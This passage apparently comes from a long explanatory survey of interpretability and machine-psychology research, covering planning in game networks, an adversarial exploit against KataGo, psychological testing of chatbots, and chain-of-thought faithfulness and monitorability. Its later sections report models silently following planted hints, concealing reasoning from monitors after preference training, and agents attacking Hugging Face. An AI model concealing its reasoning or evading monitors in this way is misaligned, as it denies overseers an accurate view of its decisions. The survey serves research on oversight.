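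Jenner and colleagues noted that they could not describe the exact algorithm, had followed only one line of play at a time, and had deliberately chosen positions that call for look-ahead. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considered several alternative lines, but that this varied greatly with the position.

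Later work has split the computation into smaller pieces. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced Leela's main components with simpler approximations whose parts people can interpret. They traced the tactical considerations behind individual moves and reported that the network processes them in parallel. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* reports that one component of a different chess network mostly suppresses "aimless" knight moves.

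But researchers can correctly identify look-ahead in a network and still wrongly explain its move, because the look-ahead may not decide what the network plays. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied "forgotten" puzzles, in which Leela appears to find the solution partway through its computation but then plays something else. The paper concludes that learned habits about which moves are usually good can override the look-ahead.

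The clearest evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned from rewards alone, with no built-in search. They used probes to find plans in the agent's activations, watched the plans form, and showed that changing them changed what the agent did. The agent's planning resembled a search that works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal at the same time.

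Extra thinking time also helps this type of agent. Its solve rate improves by 4.7% when experimenters show it the first image of a puzzle ten times before it moves, according to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that such a network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level. This gives it more time to compute, though someone who saw only the behaviour might reasonably conclude that the agent was lost. They also found a plan in its activations that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead.

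### When a winning program misjudges the board

A program that wins does not necessarily understand the game. The Go program KataGo plays at a superhuman level but still loses to a trick that a person can learn.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to exploit mistakes made by the Go program KataGo. The opponent gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring because KataGo doesn't respond to the danger in time. One of the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

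More searching did not solve the problem. The opponent could beat KataGo even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions for each move, more than 10,000 times the 800 simulations that AlphaZero used in training. Silver and colleagues had argued that AlphaZero's search copes well with a network's errors because they tend to cancel out when averaged over many positions. But errors cancel out only when some are too high and others too low, so if the network overrates nearly every position with a ring in it, the average will also be too high.

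KataGo's developer added examples of such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the program still lost 65% of its games to a retrained opponent in one test. After the developer added more examples, another retrained opponent beat a later version 56% of the time, even though KataGo was examining 65,536 positions a move. These win rates are lower than in the original attack, so the training helped. But the new opponent won with a larger, more oblong ring. According to the paper, such differences in shape have little effect on correct play, and people handle all of them easily. KataGo had apparently learned to deal with particular rings without learning the general principle.

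*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical paper that uses Othello-GPT as an example, judges understanding by whether a system has an internal model that tracks the facts and whether it uses that model in its predictions. By this standard, understanding can be partial. KataGo may have a good internal model of ordinary positions and a bad one of rings. Its wins don't reveal the bad part because ordinary opponents rarely produce the positions that would expose it. Similarly, the taxi model's predictions looked excellent until Vafa and colleagues added detours.

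Skill in one game does not carry over to another. AlphaZero's learning method works for chess, shogi and Go, but the network it produces for chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. An explanation of one network's decisions may likewise be of little use in explaining another's, even if both networks learned by the same method.

### What carries over to language models

Games make this research easier because software can supply the right answers. A short program can work out the contents of every square after any sequence of Othello moves, so Nanda and colleagues could use 3.5 million game sequences to train their probes. When they edited the model's internal representation of the board, the rules determined exactly which moves should become legal. Researchers have no comparable rules when they test whether a chatbot refused a request because it represented the request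 as harmful. People have to label which requests are harmful, and they will disagree about some of them.

Size is another obstacle. Othello-GPT has 25 million weights and does one job, while a large language model can have many billions and answer questions about almost anything. Even Leela seems to mix look-ahead with simpler heuristics, so it would be unwise to assume that a large language model's decisions all come from one procedure.

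Jenner and colleagues warned that their results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models, partly because looking ahead may be unusually useful in chess. But they showed that a network can learn a complex procedure without being trained specifically to do so. Researchers have since found some evidence of planning in a commercial language model, though van Duijn and colleagues describe it as limited and covering only a single line of text.

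The experimental method carries over better than the findings. In their false-belief experiments, Zhu and colleagues read a piece of information from the activations, changed it, and checked whether the answers changed, much as the Othello researchers had. But an Othello player can check the probe's reading against the board, whereas "what this character believes" is only the researchers' interpretation of a story.

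## Testing language models with psychology experiments

Psychologists often test whether someone can reason about other people's beliefs with stories, such as one in which someone moves a character's chocolate while he is away. Early language models such as GPT-3 struggled with these stories, and later ones often do as well as people. But small changes to a story can still make a model fail, so a correct answer may mean only that the story was familiar. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead used games in which the model had to anticipate an opponent. The study is a good example of how a psychology experiment on a model runs from start to finish.

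### From a game to a strategy

In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The participant always played the employee against a computer program. The program adapted to the participant's choices and accounted for what the participant might expect it to do, so an employee who shirked out of habit would soon get caught.

The researchers turned the game into text but kept the payoffs, the opponent and the 150 rounds of the human version. They also had the models play a second game, rock-paper-scissors, against opponents at three levels of sophistication. Models have biases in the ordinary version of rock-paper-scissors, so they replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z.

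Between August and October 2025, the study collected games from 2,099 "agents", each a separate run of one of a few models. More runs of GPT-5 make the estimate for GPT-5 more precise, but they aren't a sample of AI systems in the way that the study's 251 human participants are a sample of people.

Sixty-seven of those people played the inspection game and provided the baseline. In a second prompt, the researchers asked three of the models to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. The table shows the mean points per round.

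| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |

GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 with the second prompt, did about as well as people. All the others did significantly worse.

The researchers fitted four mathematical descriptions of a player to the sequences of choices, because these scores don't show how anyone played. The first player repeats whatever has worked before. The second tracks the employer's habits, and the third also considers how its own choices will influence the employer. The fourth chooses at random with fixed probabilities and doesn't learn. Each description gives a probability for every choice, so the researchers could compare how well the four predicted choices left out of the fitting. The third predicted people's choices best.

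Sohail and colleagues report that the models also showed signs of anticipating their opponent, to a degree that depended on the model's provider and size. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 reasoned more steps ahead as its opponents became more sophisticated, and it outperformed the human participants.

The researchers credit the second prompt with improving the models' reasoning about the employer. That can't fully explain Gemini's improvement, because its score rose by more than half even though its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. The prompt may have helped by making Gemini vary its choices, since the groups that switched more often tended to earn more.

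### What an answer is evidence for

Yax and Palminteri (2026), in *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, offer a Bayesian framework for drawing conclusions from the behaviour of any kind of system. An experimenter starts with some confidence in each possible explanation, then revises it according to how well each explanation predicts the answers. For two explanations, A and B, Bayes' rule is

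P(A | answers) / P(B | answers) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(answers | A) / P(answers | B)]

Suppose a model solves a famous puzzle. It may have worked out the solution (A) or remembered it from its training text (B). Both explanations predict a correct answer, say with a probability of 95%, so the last ratio is 1 and the experimenter has learned nothing. Now the experimenter changes the puzzle so that the remembered solution is wrong. If A predicts a correct answer with a probability of 90% and B with 10%, the ratio is 9. Someone who started with even odds should now be 90% confident that the model worked it out. (All these figures are invented.)

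This is why experimenters rewrite familiar tests, and why a hundred answers to one prompt can be weaker evidence than ten answers to each of ten prompts. The hundred answers show how much the model varies at random, but any quirk in the prompt's wording may affect them all.

Yax and Palminteri also want experimenters to consider a model's "umwelt", the way it perceives and interacts with the world. A person playing rock-paper-scissors sees a hand, while a language model receives a sequence of tokens. If the model plays badly, the cause may be how the experimenter turned the game into text.

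Some researchers go further in removing familiar content. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) adapts a test of causal reasoning that 48 New York University students had taken for an earlier study. In the test, two causes can produce the same effect. Once you know that the effect happened and that one cause was present, the other becomes less likely. The researchers gave some variables nonsense names such as "xLd6GncfBA", so the model could not rely on what it had read about the weather or the economy. In other versions, they added irrelevant sentences to see whether the answers changed.

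In a long task, the human average can be a crude baseline, because what a person does next depends on what has happened so far. For *mini-psych-agent* (2026), researchers trained a neural network for each task on the choices of more than 500 people. This lets them compare a language model's choice with what people would probably have done after the same history.

### Decision and reasoning tasks

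Many early experiments tested whether models make the same errors of judgement as people. GPT-3 made several of them, but by 2024 Hagendorff and his co-authors reported that such errors had largely disappeared from the newest models. Those models may reason better, or their training data may have included the tests.

A language model that gets a reasoning test wrong may not be making the mistake people make. *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations* describes an experiment in which Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave models brain-teasers that usually mislead people. The models' wrong answers differed from the ones people give.

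Correct answers can be just as misleading about strategy. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) borrows tests from psychophysics, the study of how people judge quantities such as length and duration. In some of these tests, people receive two imperfect measurements of the same thing. The best estimate gives each measurement a weight that depends on its reliability:

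estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the measurements and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of their errors. If one ruler gives 10 cm with a variance of 1 and another gives 16 cm with a variance of 2, the best estimate is 12 cm. A participant who ignores the second ruler will still do quite well, until the first one becomes unreliable. The researchers found that some highly accurate models did not use robust strategies, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the problem.

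### Personality questionnaires

Psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with measurement, uses questionnaire answers as evidence of traits that nobody can observe directly. Researchers have given many such questionnaires to language models, usually to learn how the model describes itself rather than to have it judge or act out another person's character.

Psychologists at Johannes Gutenberg University in Mainz compared the self-descriptions of seven models, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, with those of 70 people. Their study appeared in Scientific Reports in 2026, and the Romanian news agency Mediafax reported the results. The researchers tested each model up to ten times and found that its self-descriptions were fairly consistent. The models described themselves as more conscientious, more cooperative and more emotionally stable than the people did.

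This is roughly how a company would want its assistant to come across, and it may reflect training more than anything else about the model. Other questionnaires have given less flattering results. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) cites a study in which GPT models scored higher than the average person on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. Taken literally, the two sets of scores would describe a model that is diligent and agreeable but also high in psychopathy, though the studies used different models and tests.

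The Mainz participants also wrote about their interests, hopes and reactions to stress. Ten human judges were right 83% of the time about whether a person or a chatbot had written a text, while six chatbots were right 67% of the time. People wrote more about feelings and relationships than the chatbots did. So a model's questionnaire scores can fall within the human range even when its open-ended answers don't read like a person's.

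The procedure can also hide useful information. For *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, researchers gave each model a 44-item questionnaire 20 times and repeated any question until the model answered with a number from 1 to 5. This produces a complete set of scores but discards any answer in which a model objected to the question.

### Chatbots as therapy clients

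In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), of the University of Luxembourg, treated chatbots as psychotherapy clients, a method they called PsAIch. They first asked the chatbots ordinary therapy questions about their early years, relationships and fears, then gave them a large set of clinical questionnaires.

ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all took the role of client. Gemini compared part of its training to growing up with "Strict Parents" and described its reaction to past errors as "Algorithmic Scar Tissue". None of the prompts had suggested that training was traumatic. Claude repeatedly refused to be the client, said that it had no feelings, and redirected the concern to the user.

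The scores depended on how the researchers delivered the questions. The GAD-7 is a seven-item anxiety questionnaire with a maximum score of 21. In a person, 10 or more suggests at least moderate anxiety. One version of ChatGPT scored 12 when the questions came one at a time and 0 when they came all at once. Gemini 3.0 Pro's score rose from 15 to 19 with the same change. ChatGPT often recognised the questionnaire when it received all the questions together, and the researchers think this is why it gave healthier answers.

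They then ran 525 controlled sessions, without Claude, to find out what produced the stories. In 100 of these they changed only the therapist's manner. The average GAD-7 score was 13.1 with a warm therapist and 14.0 with one who reflected and reframed each answer. It was 0.04 with a neutral interviewer and 0 with one who declined to engage emotionally. A drop from 13 to 0 suggests that the questionnaire was mostly measuring the conversation, although a person might also admit to more anxiety when talking to a sympathetic listener.

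The chatbots could name the questionnaire in all 100 sessions, so recognising it can't fully explain these differences. However, the researchers checked this at the end of each session, so some chatbots may not have recognised it while answering.

Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the models have a stable "alignment conflict schema", a recurring set of themes about training, evaluation, limits and worth. They think the therapist's manner determines whether the models express these themes in emotional or technical language. They don't claim that the models suffer. Some of their evidence is good. The themes appeared in the first answers, and putting each question in a fresh chat made little difference overall, so the chatbots had not simply settled into a role as the conversation went on. When the researchers banned words such as "training" and "safety filters", the share of answers that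 explicitly mentioned training fell from 17.1% to 1.1%, but the share that mentioned shame hardly changed.

The problem is that their list of themes includes training and limits as well as shame and fear. A chatbot that accurately describes its strengths and weaknesses will probably mention training and limits. When the therapist declined to engage emotionally, the models averaged 0.27 emotional themes per answer and 2.74 technical ones. The themes that persisted across conditions were therefore largely ones that need no psychological explanation.

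The experiments are more convincing as a warning about testing. A mental-health chatbot could harm a vulnerable user by telling them it feels ashamed, and an auditor who questioned it in a neutral tone would probably never see this.

### A psychiatrist's sessions with Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic published a more sympathetic assessment in its system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners. An outside psychiatrist spent about 20 hours with an early version of the model, in blocks of four to six hours. Each block was a single conversation split into half-hour sessions, so the model could refer back to what it had said earlier.

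The psychiatrist used a psychodynamic approach, in which the therapist encourages a patient to say whatever comes to mind and looks for hidden conflicts in it. Claude's main concerns were being alone and lacking continuity, uncertainty about its identity, and a compulsion to perform and earn its worth. The psychiatrist described a "relatively healthy neurotic organization" with good impulse control and a firm grasp of reality, along with exaggerated worry and compulsive compliance.

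The psychiatrist also wrote 475 prompts to compare Claude models. Of these, 400 were emotionally charged and meant to provoke one of eight psychological defences, such as denial or rationalisation, and 75 were controls. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the replies. It detected a defence in 2% of Mythos Preview's replies, compared with 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15% for the older Claude Opus 4. Other researchers could repeat this test more easily than the interviews, though a judge that isn't a Claude model would be better.

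Anthropic calls the work exploratory and says its implications for real behaviour are hard to predict, but the system card suggests that Claude is likely to judge its own behaviour accurately when it faces internal conflict. One psychiatrist's conversations are limited evidence for that conclusion, especially since the Luxembourg experiments showed how much an interviewer's manner can matter. Claude had refused the client's role in those experiments, whereas Mythos Preview talked to a psychiatrist for 20 hours. These were different versions of Claude in different settings, but the contrast makes it harder to treat either reaction as typical.

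The consistent personality may come from training. A separate outside assessment in the system card found that Mythos Preview's behaviour and self-descriptions closely matched the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. A personality that comes from training can still be real, because it can influence what the model does. But the psychiatrist may have heard a description of a character that the model had learned well, and only its behaviour outside the interview could show how accurate that description is.

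### Does the test still measure the trait?

Psychologists distinguish between reliability, whether a test gives consistent results, and validity, whether it measures what it is supposed to. The Mainz study found that the models' self-descriptions were fairly reliable, but a model could produce the same profile every time without having the traits it describes.

A model can also answer a questionnaire by imitating its training text, whether or not it has the trait being measured. In 2025, Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 20-item anxiety questionnaire. Its score was low at first, high after it read an account of a traumatic event, and in between when a relaxation exercise followed the account. GPT-4 may have entered a state that resembles anxiety. It could also have produced the same scores by continuing the text in a plausible way, because its training text contains many descriptions of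 how people feel after traumatic events and how they answer questionnaires.

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced similar states in them. None had ruled out this explanation. Schulz and Scheuber suggest asking other models to predict how a person, and a model, would score after reading the same text. If these models correctly predict that the score will rise, the rise is not evidence of an internal state. If their predictions are consistently wrong, something more interesting may be happening, and researchers should look inside the tested model.

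Researchers can also check whether scores from different tests fit together. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) compared simulated GPT respondents with 111 Italian students in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?* They point out that, besides producing plausible scores, the answers should vary and the traits should relate to one another as they do in people. For example, people who score high on anxiety usually also score high on neuroticism, the tendency to have negative emotions. In the Luxembourg study, Gemini scored close to the maximum on a worry questionnaire in several conditions, yet all three chatbots had comparatively low neuroticism scores on a personality test. A psychologist who saw this mismatch in a human patient would suspect a problem with the testing.

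### Do stated beliefs predict decisions?

A model's statements are more useful if they predict what it will do. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether they do, using decisions about uncertain facts. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 outputs. Some were probability estimates and others were decisions, such as whether to test the patient.

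If a model behaves as though it has a belief about a patient, a single number z, its degree of belief that the patient has the disease, should predict all 16 outputs. For decisions where the prompt specifies when to act, Smolin and Wilder used this formula:

logit P(act) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The threshold τ is the degree of belief above which the model ought to act, α is a general tendency to act or not, and β is how sharply the model responds to its belief. If missing a disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, τ is one third. A model with α = 0, β = 2 and a belief of 50% would then order the test 80% of the time. With a much higher β, it would order the test almost every time.

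Smolin and Wilder estimated z from one group of answers and used it to predict another. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. For the strongest models, the predictions stayed accurate when the researchers described a decision as a bet instead of a threshold, or tested an area they had not used to fit the formula.

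This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for predicting some of what strong models do. It covers only questions with two possible answers, and the models' choices were hypothetical. A model can also be perfectly consistent about a false belief.

Statements about preferences look less dependable. The outside assessment in Mythos Preview's system card found that the model was largely consistent about which tasks it preferred, but that its stated preferences only weakly predicted its choices among harmless tasks. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but it didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones. A company that wants to know what its model prefers would learn more by offering it choices than by asking it.

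### Tests designed for models

One answer to these problems is to stop looking for human traits. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose measuring tendencies that matter in a machine whether or not it has an inner life. One example is calibration, which is whether the answers a model gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Another is how easily a confident but mistaken user can get the model to abandon a correct answer. They would report a profile of such measurements instead of a single score, and repeat the tests under different conditions and over time. Both work for a company called Evolutionairy AI, and their paper is a proposal, without measurements showing that the profiles predict how a model behaves in use.

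Their approach has a clear advantage over an anxiety questionnaire, because researchers can check a calibration score against the facts. But new tests can still have the same problems as older ones. For example, once developers train models to do well on a test of suggestibility, a good score may show only that the model has learned the test.

Hagendorff and his co-authors would also rely less on self-report. They recommend experiments in which a model with a certain ability should behave differently from a model without it, with controls to rule out other explanations for the behaviour. They add that failure is also ambiguous, since people who can do arithmetic still make mistakes in it.

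Good experiments can rule out many explanations, but they can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour. Sohail and colleagues compared four descriptions of a player in the inspection game, but a fifth that nobody thought of might have predicted the same choices as the winning one. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio of two explanations that predict the same answers is 1, so more answers of the same kind don't change the odds between them.

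This becomes an obstacle with the chatbot that refused to "kill" a frozen program. A researcher could give it a harmless sentence containing "kill" and a threatening one without any violent words. If it refused only the harmless sentence, it would probably be reacting to the word alone. If it refused only the threat, the researcher would suspect that it represents harm. But it might refuse both, because a network can contain both mechanisms, and the researcher still wouldn't know which had produced the original refusal.

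## Whether a model's own account can be trusted

The chatbot that refused to "kill" a frozen program can give two accounts of its decision, one in any chain of thought it wrote before refusing and another in its answer if the user later asks why. Researchers often treat the chain of thought as a description of how a model decided. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built chain of thought into a model or dataset also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

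A model reads its chain of thought as it produces each new token, so the chain of thought can help cause the decision. An explanation written after the decision can't have caused it, but may still be accurate, because a transformer can draw on activations from earlier in the conversation.

Training can improve a model's written reasoning and its later explanations without making either faithful. Developers train reasoning models largely by letting them attempt problems and reinforcing whatever they wrote when the final answer is right. This makes useful steps more common, even if they leave out something that influenced the answer. Training on ratings of replies has more influence on explanations given afterwards. Raters can tell whether an explanation is clear and sensible, but they can't see the model's activations, so they may rate a plausible invented explanation as highly as a true one.

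### The hint experiment

Researchers can test whether a model's account leaves out a cause of its answer by supplying a cause themselves and checking whether the model mentions it. Chen and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), and Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights in *Lie to Me* (2026).

The model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. Suppose it chooses C. The researcher asks the question again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, which is wrong. If the model sticks with C or moves to D, the researcher leaves the case out. If it moves to B, the hint probably changed the answer, and another language model judges whether the written reasoning admits this. The result is a simple fraction:

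faithfulness rate = switches to the hinted answer that admit the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

Other hints include a statement that the model chose B in an earlier conversation, an answer key in the question's metadata, and a claim that B comes from unauthorised access to the answers.

Young reports that in the 2025 experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The 12 models he tested ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and averaged 69.7% over 10,276 switches. A model's size predicted little, and the type of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged using stolen answers 79.4% of the time, but following the professor only 53.9% and following their own supposed earlier answer 35.5%.

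These figures don't show that models became more faithful between the two studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one and 74.8% in the other, but Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judges used different criteria. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by another method, the average rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. The measured rate depends heavily on the method, though both studies found that models often don't mention a hint that changed their answer.

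Rewarding right answers can also teach a model to use hints without teaching it to mention them. Young describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more, but the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

People who read only the final answer learn even less. When Young searched for words associated with each hint, he found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning and never in an answer. Young thinks the models suppress the admission. A simpler possibility is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

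### What a missing hint means

A model may change its answer when asked the same question twice, so a switch to the hinted answer doesn't prove that the hint caused it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes this objection to a whole family of such tests. In an invented example, a model switches to the hinted answer 30 times and mentions the hint in 15 of them, a rate of 50%. If 10 of the switches where it didn't mention the hint would have happened anyway, the model mentioned 15 of the 20 hints that had an effect, or 75%. Careful experimenters therefore also measure how often the model picks the hinted answer when there is no hint.

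*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a model can leave out a hint without reasoning unfaithfully, since no step-by-step account can report everything a network computes. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a model may omit the hint because it only slightly influences many small choices, such as which option the model examines first or which doubt it pursues. Each written step could then be a real step towards the hinted answer, with no secret decision behind it.

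That is a fair defence of the steps, but the explanation is still incomplete, because someone who asks why the model chose B instead of C wants to know about the professor.

Models also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted anything. One way to detect this is to ask whether one river is longer than another, then swap the rivers and ask again. A model that says yes both times, with a different argument each time, can't be getting its answers from a consistent comparison. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such inconsistencies on standard benchmarks. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

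### Does the model settle the answer first?

If a model already has its answer when it starts writing, its reasoning may contribute nothing. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, checked this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At many points in the chain of thought, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: reading the activations with a probe, cutting the reasoning short and instructing the model to answer at once, and showing another language model only the text so far.

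The results depended on how difficult the questions were. On MMLU, an exam-style test that mostly requires recalling facts, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

Boppana and colleagues measured this by comparing how fast the probe and the text reader improved as the reasoning went on. A difference near 0 means that the answer emerged in the text at about the same rate as in the activations. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two benchmarks differed less, at 0.435 and 0.227, so even on GPQA Diamond's hard questions, the rates for its text and activations matched less closely than DeepSeek-R1's.

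The team also stopped the models as soon as the probe reached high confidence. This saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond with similar accuracy, which is good evidence that much of the writing on easy questions was unnecessary. "Theater" may still be too harsh a word, because a person who remembers an answer might reasonably check it before committing, and that check, written out, would look much like the models' extra text.

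Some of the writing did reflect changes inside the model. Passages of backtracking or sudden realisation appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot. But the researchers couldn't consistently match these passages to shifts at the same moment, so a phrase such as "wait, that's wrong" is a better sign that the model is uncertain about the question than that it changed its mind at that point.

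### When the model needs the written steps

The case for trusting a model's chain of thought is strongest on hard problems. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it produces the next token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result when computing later tokens. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that when a task needs more computation than the model can do before a single token, it has to do some of the work in writing, where a monitor can read it.

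They tested this with two versions of the hint experiment. The simple hint stated a wrong answer outright. The complex hint made the model calculate it, for example by giving the option's position as the remainder when 17 × 23 + 5 is divided by 4 (an invented example). The Gemini models tested often followed the simple hints without mentioning them. The models followed the complex hints at close to the rate expected by chance, and when they did follow one, they often wrote out the calculation.

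Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They used questions each model could already answer, so that it had less reason to need a hint, and calculated

Δ = rate of silently following the hint − rate of choosing that option without a hint

For simple hints, Δ ranged from 0.03 for GPT-OSS-120B and one of Nvidia's models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, Δ fell to 0.05 for GPT-5.5 and was near zero for most other models. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 0.17, though it had received a different type of complex hint. Opus 4.8 still often followed complex hints, but it almost always reported doing so.

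GPT-5.5's high figure calls for some caution because outsiders usually see only a summary of the newest commercial models' reasoning. A summary can leave out a hint that the full text mentions.

Which tasks are hard also depends on the model. Most of the eleven models needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but writing them out raised Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points. As models do more in a single round, fewer tasks will require them to write out their steps. Dhoot and colleagues found that models usually wrote out their use of a hint even when they didn't need to, which is encouraging. But nobody had told these models to hide anything, and they might stop writing it out if training penalised them for what a monitor finds. The experiment also can't distinguish a model that is unable to follow a complex hint without writing it out from one that writes the hint out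 and then decides against using it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reached a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its experiments suggested that chains of thought might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR compares a chain of thought to a scratchpad for tasks that take memory or planning. On this view, a monitor should treat the text as working notes, which can be informative without fully explaining the decision.

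The argument is stronger for plans than for motives. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to carry out many dependent steps, so their notes were probably a fairly accurate record of how they did it. Their reasons may have required almost no computation. An agent could join an attack because its peers had, or recognise that it was in a test, without writing that down. One agent did mention its peers, which gave investigators useful evidence, but they could have influenced it even if it hadn't mentioned them.

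### How developers measure monitorability

These findings led researchers to focus less on faithfulness and more on monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can infer properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, since a more capable monitor may catch things a weaker one misses.

In 2025 Guan and colleagues released a set of tests for this, which *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes and uses. Some tests change the input and check whether a monitor can detect the effect on the model's reasoning, as the hint experiment does. Others use problems with only a few possible routes to a solution, and the monitor has to identify which one the model took. The rest check whether the reasoning contains evidence of a known property of the result, such as whether an action might be harmful.

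Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. DiffusionGemma wrote less than the corresponding version of Google's Gemma model but was about as easy to monitor. The comparison is incomplete because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one public dataset of the last type, so there was nothing for the monitor to detect.

Developers can also track how monitorability changes during training. Dhoot and colleagues gave simple hints to four successive versions of OLMo-3, a model whose makers publish its intermediate stages. After training on example answers, the model followed hints most often but was the most open about it. Its written reasoning would reach the right answer, point out that the hint disagreed, and then openly switch to the hinted answer. The next stage, preference training, teaches a model to favour the better of two replies. It made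 OLMo-3 follow fewer hints but conceal more of those it followed, sometimes by arguing for the hinted answer as if it had reached that answer independently. Reinforcement learning then reduced hint-following again without restoring the openness. The study covered only one family of models, but it shows that a change in training can improve a model's answers while making its reasoning less informative.

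In September 2026 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Planting a thought

A hint is part of the text, so a model can mention it without any knowledge of its own workings. Introspection would require a model to report something about its internal state that it couldn't learn by reading the conversation. Such a report is hard to check because nobody normally knows the right answer.

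Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's "model psych" team, got round this in 2025 by putting a known state there himself, in experiments he describes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). To obtain a vector for "bread", he recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its mind, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to its residual stream:

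h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation at one layer, v is the vector for "bread", and α sets the strength. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it mentioned bread, and then named the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. It usually missed weak injections, while very strong ones made it ramble about the concept. In one failed trial with "ocean" injected, it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

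To check whether the vectors simply made the model say yes, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. Yes answers did not increase. He also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought only because doing so let it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When he told it that it could discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 9 of 50 trials. Explaining the experiment in advance made a much bigger difference. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

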